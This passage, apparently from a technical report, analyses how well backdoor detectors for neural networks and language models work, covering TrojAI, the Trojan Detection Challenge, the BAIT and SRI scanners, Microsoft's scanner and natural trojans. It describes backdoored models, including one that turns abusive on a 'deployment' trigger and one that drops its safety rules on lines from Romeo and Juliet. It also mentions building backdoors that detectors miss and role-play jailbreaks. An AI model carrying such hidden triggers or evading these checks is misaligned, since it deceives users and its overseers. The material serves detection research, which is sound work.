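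s = max over classes c of (1/n²) × (number of pairs in which the change made for one image moves another into c)

where the pairs include each image with its own change. On ten small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the two clean ones scored 0.02 and 0.03 and the eight backdoored ones between 0.15 and 0.77.

To turn a score into a probability, Huster and Ekwedike used Platt scaling, which fits the two numbers a and b in

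p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b)))

to networks of known status. This also sets a threshold, because p is 0.5 when s = −b/a. As long as a is positive, the formula preserves the ranking, so only the cross-entropy can improve. They tried it on 40 clothing classifiers with 500 random choices of calibration set. The sets were balanced, so the sizes below are apparently counts per class. The AUC was 0.962 at every size.

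| Size of calibration set | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.341 |
| 3 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.275 |

Calibrating on a handful of networks was enough to meet TrojAI's goal on this easy task, and the calibration worked fairly well on new triggers. When Huster and Ekwedike calibrated on one of four triggers and tested on another, the cross-entropy ranged from 0.03 to 0.43, and nine of the 12 combinations met the goal.

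TrojAI's own networks required more training examples. On the first three rounds, with polygon-shaped triggers, one clean and one backdoored network were enough for an AUC above 0.8. Reaching a cross-entropy of 0.5, still well short of the goal, took 4 to 32 networks, depending on the round. With a quarter of each round's training set, at least 250 networks, the cross-entropy for polygon triggers was between 0.35 and 0.42. More calibration data could not have lowered it much without a better ranking, since the AUC was only 0.87 to 0.90. *EX-RAY* (2021), which adds a check for false alarms to ABS, reports leaderboard results with an average AUC of about 0.90 and a cross-entropy of about 0.32.

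### Detectors on another round's models

All these calibration sets came from the same round as the test networks. Huster and Ekwedike also trained TOP on each of the first three rounds and tested it on the others. The AUC was 0.87, 0.78 and 0.76 when the training and test rounds matched, and averaged 0.76 when they did not. The lowest values, 0.68 and 0.70, came from training on round 1 and testing on round 3, or the reverse. TOP thus still ranked networks fairly well across rounds, but they report no cross-entropy for these tests, so we don't know whether its probabilities stayed accurate.

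The programme's testers took the detectors that teams had submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4, all on image classification, and ran each one on the networks from the other two rounds. They measured only cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues describe the results for the leading teams.

| Team and round of submission | Own round | Other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 2 | good | slight success on 3, poor on 4 |
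| ARM-UCSD, round 3 | good | poor on 2 and 4 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 3 | good | several good on 2, none on 4 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 4 | good | poor on 2 and 3 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 4 | good | some good on 2, fair on 3 |

The report counts the last team's progress as a success for the programme, since its later detectors worked on a wider range of networks. But that progress was mostly on earlier rounds, whose training networks were already public. The report doesn't mention any detector from round 2 or 3 doing well on round 4. A buyer's problem is more like that test of an old detector on a new round, because the inspected network comes from a source the detector's designers have not seen. Since the testers used only cross-entropy, we also can't tell whether the detectors ranked the new networks badly or ranked them well but gave the wrong probabilities. TOP's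 AUCs suggest that the detectors could have kept some of their ability to rank networks.

Detectors can also fail on new networks from the same round. In round 4, three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers had very low cross-entropy on the training set but did poorly on the test and holdout sets, a sign that they had memorised the training networks. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the other two, and it beat the round's target. For the teams the testers examined, test results were not significantly better than holdout results, so the teams had apparently not overfit the test set through repeated submissions.

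The testers also ran into overfitting when they combined detectors. They fitted a second model to the best detectors' probabilities for the test networks, then applied it to the holdout networks. One version used LASSO, a linear regression that ignores less useful inputs, and the other used a support vector machine (SVM). The table gives cross-entropies for four of the nine rounds.

| Round | LASSO, test | LASSO, holdout | SVM, test | SVM, holdout | Best single detector, holdout |
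|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.716 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.241 |
| 8 | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.334 | 0.701 | 0.399 |

In rounds 3 and 5, both combinations beat every individual detector. In round 2, the LASSO version did worse on the holdout networks than a constant prediction of 0.5, and so did the SVM version in round 8. The testers had split the test and holdout sets from the same collection, so such failures can happen even when the networks are made the same way. When there are few detectors and they mostly agree, a rule for combining them can overfit a few hundred networks.

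### One clean model and one backdoored model

The programme deliberately published fewer training networks as it went on. The first round included 1,000, and an April 2021 round on product reviews included 48. Reese and colleagues write that in some later rounds, teams got only one clean network and one backdoored one. The aim was to encourage general methods that can adjust to a new kind of network from only one example, as a buyer might have to do.

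Two networks can be enough to set a fairly accurate threshold if the scores are well separated. In the constructed example, a threshold halfway between the scores of one clean and one backdoored shadow model would be right 94.9% of the time on average, compared with 97.7% for the best threshold. But accuracy varies a lot with the two models used, and about one defender in six would get a threshold with a false positive rate above 10%, instead of the best threshold's 2.3%, and would have no way of noticing.

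Probabilities are harder to estimate from two networks, because they depend on how much scores vary within each group. If the backdoored network scores higher than the clean one, Platt scaling fits them best with a vertical step, which gives every new network a probability of 0 or 1. A single mistake then makes the cross-entropy infinite. A team can prevent this by limiting the curve's steepness, but it has to choose the limit from experience with other networks. AUC avoids this problem, so it is practical for such rounds, but the buyer with two reference models still has to choose a threshold.

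Some of the programme's methods relied on larger collections of models. One team found that a backdoor often leaves unusually large positive weights in a network's last layer, leading to the attacker's class. The team added up the weights for each class and applied Dixon's Q-test, which checks for a single outlier in a small sample. Because the normal variation between classes differs with the architecture and dataset, the team proposed setting the threshold on a large set of clean and backdoored networks like TrojAI's. In the programme's later analysis, many detectors worked across different architectures but were very sensitive to the learning rate and the number of epochs, the same settings that changed MNTD's scores.

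### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, scored detectors by AUC from the start. Mazeika and colleagues describe the main task as classifying each network as clean or trojaned, but participants had to submit only scores. For this task, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, and divided them evenly into training, validation and test sets. They made the backdoors harder to find by adding them to clean networks and keeping the altered networks similar to clean ones.

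| Entry | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exness (winner) | 99.98% |
| QCRI | 99.96% |
| HRI | 99.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% |
| MNTD | 63.4% |
| ABS | 62.9% |

The last three are the organisers' baselines. MNTD had a high AUC in its original tests but was not far above chance here. The winning team calculated simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained regressions on them, but used a different approach for some types of network.

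With an AUC this high, some threshold must classify almost all the test networks correctly. If the 1,000 test networks were 500 trojaned and 500 clean, they form 250,000 trojaned-clean pairs, and an AUC of 99.98% means that about 50 of those pairs are in the wrong order. The best threshold would then make at most nine errors, because ten would require at least 55 misordered pairs, so it would classify at least 99.1% of the networks correctly. The results don't show whether the winners could have chosen that threshold before seeing the test labels. They probably could have come close, because they had 1,000 labelled training networks made in the same way as the test ones, but a buyer who inspects a network from an unknown source has no such set.

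The organisers also forbade participants to train their own backdoored networks, so that teams with more computing power would have no advantage. As a result, nobody tested how well a threshold would work if participants set it using shadow models they had trained themselves. Huster and colleagues later applied their weight classifier to the challenge's training networks, holding out a tenth at a time. Before choosing weights, they sorted the values in each layer by size, because networks trained from different random starting points can store the same function in a different order. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. They report only AUC for these networks, although they had also reported cross-entropy for TrojAI's leaderboard.

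In a separate track, participants tried to build backdoored networks that existing detectors could not distinguish from clean ones. The final round used 1,000 digit classifiers made with one of the leading methods from that track. MNTD's AUC on them was 49.8%, while two teams reached 100%. Teams did not have to choose a threshold in this round either.

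## Scanning language models: few reference models and natural triggers

The winners of the Trojan Detection Challenge had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from. When TrojAI began testing large language models in April 2024, its teams got two models, both backdoored. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the public description of that round, refers anyone who wants a clean model to Hugging Face. But NIST had trained all its test models further on text it kept secret, so a clean model from Hugging Face might score differently just because it lacked that training.

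### Why reference models are scarce

For MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models per task. The models in NIST's round were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each takes up 14 gigabytes, so 4,096 would take up 57 terabytes. NIST allowed detectors 30 minutes to score each model. At that rate, scoring the 3,000 clean models needed to establish a false positive rate of 0.1% would take two months.

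Defenders therefore usually take an existing base model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on a smaller dataset. The resulting models share most of what they learned, including any quirk of the base model that raises its score. A defender who fine-tunes twenty clean versions of Llama 2 can measure how much fine-tuning changes a score, but learns little about how clean models built on a different base would score.

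A detector for language models also can't compare classes with one another, as Neural Cleanse does. A detector can try all 43 possible targets of a traffic-sign classifier, but a language model produces text, and the attacker may want a fixed sentence, insecure code or just a condescending tone. The triggers are just as open-ended. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or parts of words), which allows about 2.6 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Reese and colleagues add that an abstract idea or the context of a conversation can also act as a trigger.

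### A perfect AUC on twelve models

TrojAI's earlier language rounds used smaller models, built for tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. The table shows results from a Purdue University team.

| Round | Task | Clean test models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sentiment | 252 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 240 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 192 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
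| 8 | Question answering | 180 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 9 | All three tasks | 216 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 19 | Text generation (Llama 2) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

In round 19, a team from the research institute SRI also had an AUC of 1.00, with a cross-entropy of 0.28. The test set held six clean and six backdoored models, and both teams scored every backdoored model above every clean one. Random scores would do that once in 924 attempts on average, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But a threshold that raised no false alarms on the six clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%.

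The cross-entropies don't show how good the verdicts were. An average loss of 0.28 over 12 models is a total of about 3.4, and each probability on the wrong side of 0.5 adds at least 0.69. Up to four of the six clean models could therefore have been above 0.5, as long as all the backdoored ones were higher still. But a cautious detector that gave every backdoored model 0.76 and every clean one 0.24 would have about the same loss and make no mistakes.

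### Looking for memorised text

Both teams relied on the fact that a backdoored language model has memorised something unusual. SRI's score compares how likely a piece of text y is after a piece of text x with how likely it is in general:

score = P(x, y) × log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The logarithm is zero if x does not change the model's probability of y, and large if x makes an otherwise improbable y likely, as a trigger does with the attacker's response. The detector generates candidate sequences and looks for suspiciously high scores.

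The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns to continue that sentence once it has begun. BAIT appends the same token to each of a set of ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. It follows the most probable continuations, drops those where the model is too uncertain, and repeats the search for every token in the vocabulary. Given the first token of the attacker's sentence, a backdoored model should produce the rest with high probability, whatever the prompt. The team proves a lower bound on that probability under certain assumptions. BAIT flags a model if its final score, called the Q-score, is above 0.9.

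Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on 125 models. Twelve came from TrojAI. The team fine-tuned another 110 from four base models, leaving half of them clean, and backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. Reese and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms at the threshold of 0.9. With 61 clean models, even zero false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 4.8%. That limit assumes the 61 models are independent, but they all descend from the same four base models. If false alarms depended entirely on the base model, the effective sample size would be four, and the limit would be 53%.

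### Backdoors that work less often

NIST included a backdoored model in round 19 only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers in the programme later ran the best detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out, in which every trigger fell short of 95%. Four teams had reached an AUC of 1.00 in the competition, but their results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

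Weak triggers reduced AUC much less in round 15, which covered question answering. The median submission's AUC fell by less than 0.05, although most of the triggers scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a success measure for which the round had required 0.75. The clean models were the same as before, so any loss came from lower scores on the backdoored ones. At a threshold set on clean models, the detectors would have missed more backdoors.

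A trigger that works only a third of the time may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to AI News, it too relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their training data, along with telltale patterns in their attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the output it produces. Microsoft's security team told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner has a low false positive rate.

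*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor with a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the bound used throughout, zero out of 13 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%, so this result does not show that the rate is low. The detection rate of 88% is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 96%.

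In six other models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

### Clean models that look backdoored

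A clean model may react to some input pattern much as a backdoored model reacts to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan, or a natural vulnerability if nobody has tried to exploit it. In their example, a classifier of aerial photographs has learned to associate sports fields with schools, so it may label a military base with a soccer field as a school. An army that knew this could build a soccer field to disguise its base. A detector that reconstructs triggers can find such a pattern as easily as a planted one.

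To look for candidates, TrojAI's analysts took each team's best submission in each of the first 12 rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half the teams had wrongly classified as trojaned at a threshold of 0.5. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. In the language rounds, the share ranged from 4% in rounds 7 and 8 to 14% in round 5.

Chance could account for some of these. If four teams each misjudged a random 10% of the clean models, at least two of them would agree on about 5%. But half of the 36 candidates in round 5 had been trained on just one of the 11 available datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. The analysts compared this with random selections of clean models and found that it would very rarely happen by chance. They couldn't tell whether the models had learned real shortcuts from the reviews or the detectors had simply made errors. In several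 rounds the candidates had also had more adversarial training than other clean models, though many models with the same settings were not candidates.

The researchers also searched more directly, by trying to find small patches that would make each of round 11's traffic-sign classifiers misread signs in a consistent way. Apart from patches that recreated a planted trigger, they report none that worked on more than 80% of images, whereas planted triggers nearly always worked. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's results. But round 11 was an odd choice for this search, because only one of its 108 clean models had been a candidate.

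The gap between clean and backdoored models is narrower in object detection. Reese and colleagues report that patches can succeed more than half the time on clean models, while the trigger reconstructed from a real backdoor often succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time.

The chapter on large language models defines natural trojans but does not measure how common they are, and its experiments use deliberately backdoored models. There is some reason to expect false positives, since clean language models memorise text too. SRI's team also tried its memorisation score on a benchmark for extracting ordinary training data, where it brought small improvements. A score that helps find such data could well be high for a clean model that has memorised a lot of it.

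### What a small tail does to a threshold

In the earlier constructed example, clean models' scores follow N(−2, 1) and backdoored models' scores follow N(2, 1). If 7% of the clean models have a natural trigger and score exactly like backdoored ones, the AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.96, but the false positive rate at a threshold of 0 rises from 2.3% to 9.0%.

To flag only 1% of all clean models, the defender now has to raise the threshold until six in seven of those with natural triggers get through. Backdoored models have the same scores as these models, so six in seven of them get through as well. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% drops from 95% to 14%.

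A small set of reference models may not include any with a natural trigger. A random sample of 13 clean models would contain none 39% of the time, and a sample of six would contain none 65% of the time. The defender would then set a threshold based only on the 93% of clean models without natural triggers. The risk is greater with fine-tuned reference models, because a whole family may share a base model that happens to have no natural trigger.

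### When is a flag a false alarm?

In TrojAI, a model counted as backdoored if NIST had planted a trigger in it. If a detector found a working trigger in a model where NIST had planted none, that counted as a false positive. Someone who downloads the model may not consider it one, because an attacker who discovers the trigger can use it whatever its origin. Microsoft also writes that both malicious activity and "benign failures" could produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

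The choice of label changes the measured error rates a great deal. At a threshold of 0, the false positive rate is 9.0% if the 7% in the example count as clean and 2.3% if they count as backdoored. A platform that wants to ban whoever uploaded a model needs the first definition, since it is accusing the uploader. A hospital deciding whether to install the model would probably prefer the second.

Testing a reconstructed trigger doesn't show whether it was planted, because natural triggers work too. *EX-RAY*, the check for false alarms mentioned earlier, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones in image classifiers. It finds the internal features that distinguish two classes on clean images, then the features that the reconstructed trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. This requires another cut-off, for how much overlap is enough,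 and two classes to compare, which a language model producing free text doesn't have.

Some scanners leave a person to judge whether a model is trojaned. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that returns groups of prompts related to a suspected trigger. One test model turned abusive when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top group was phrases about deployment, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* that made it drop its safety rules. The method returned prompts that disguise a request as role-play by an archaic character. These prompts describe the planted trigger fairly well, but they are also a generic way to jailbreak a language model and might work on a clean one.
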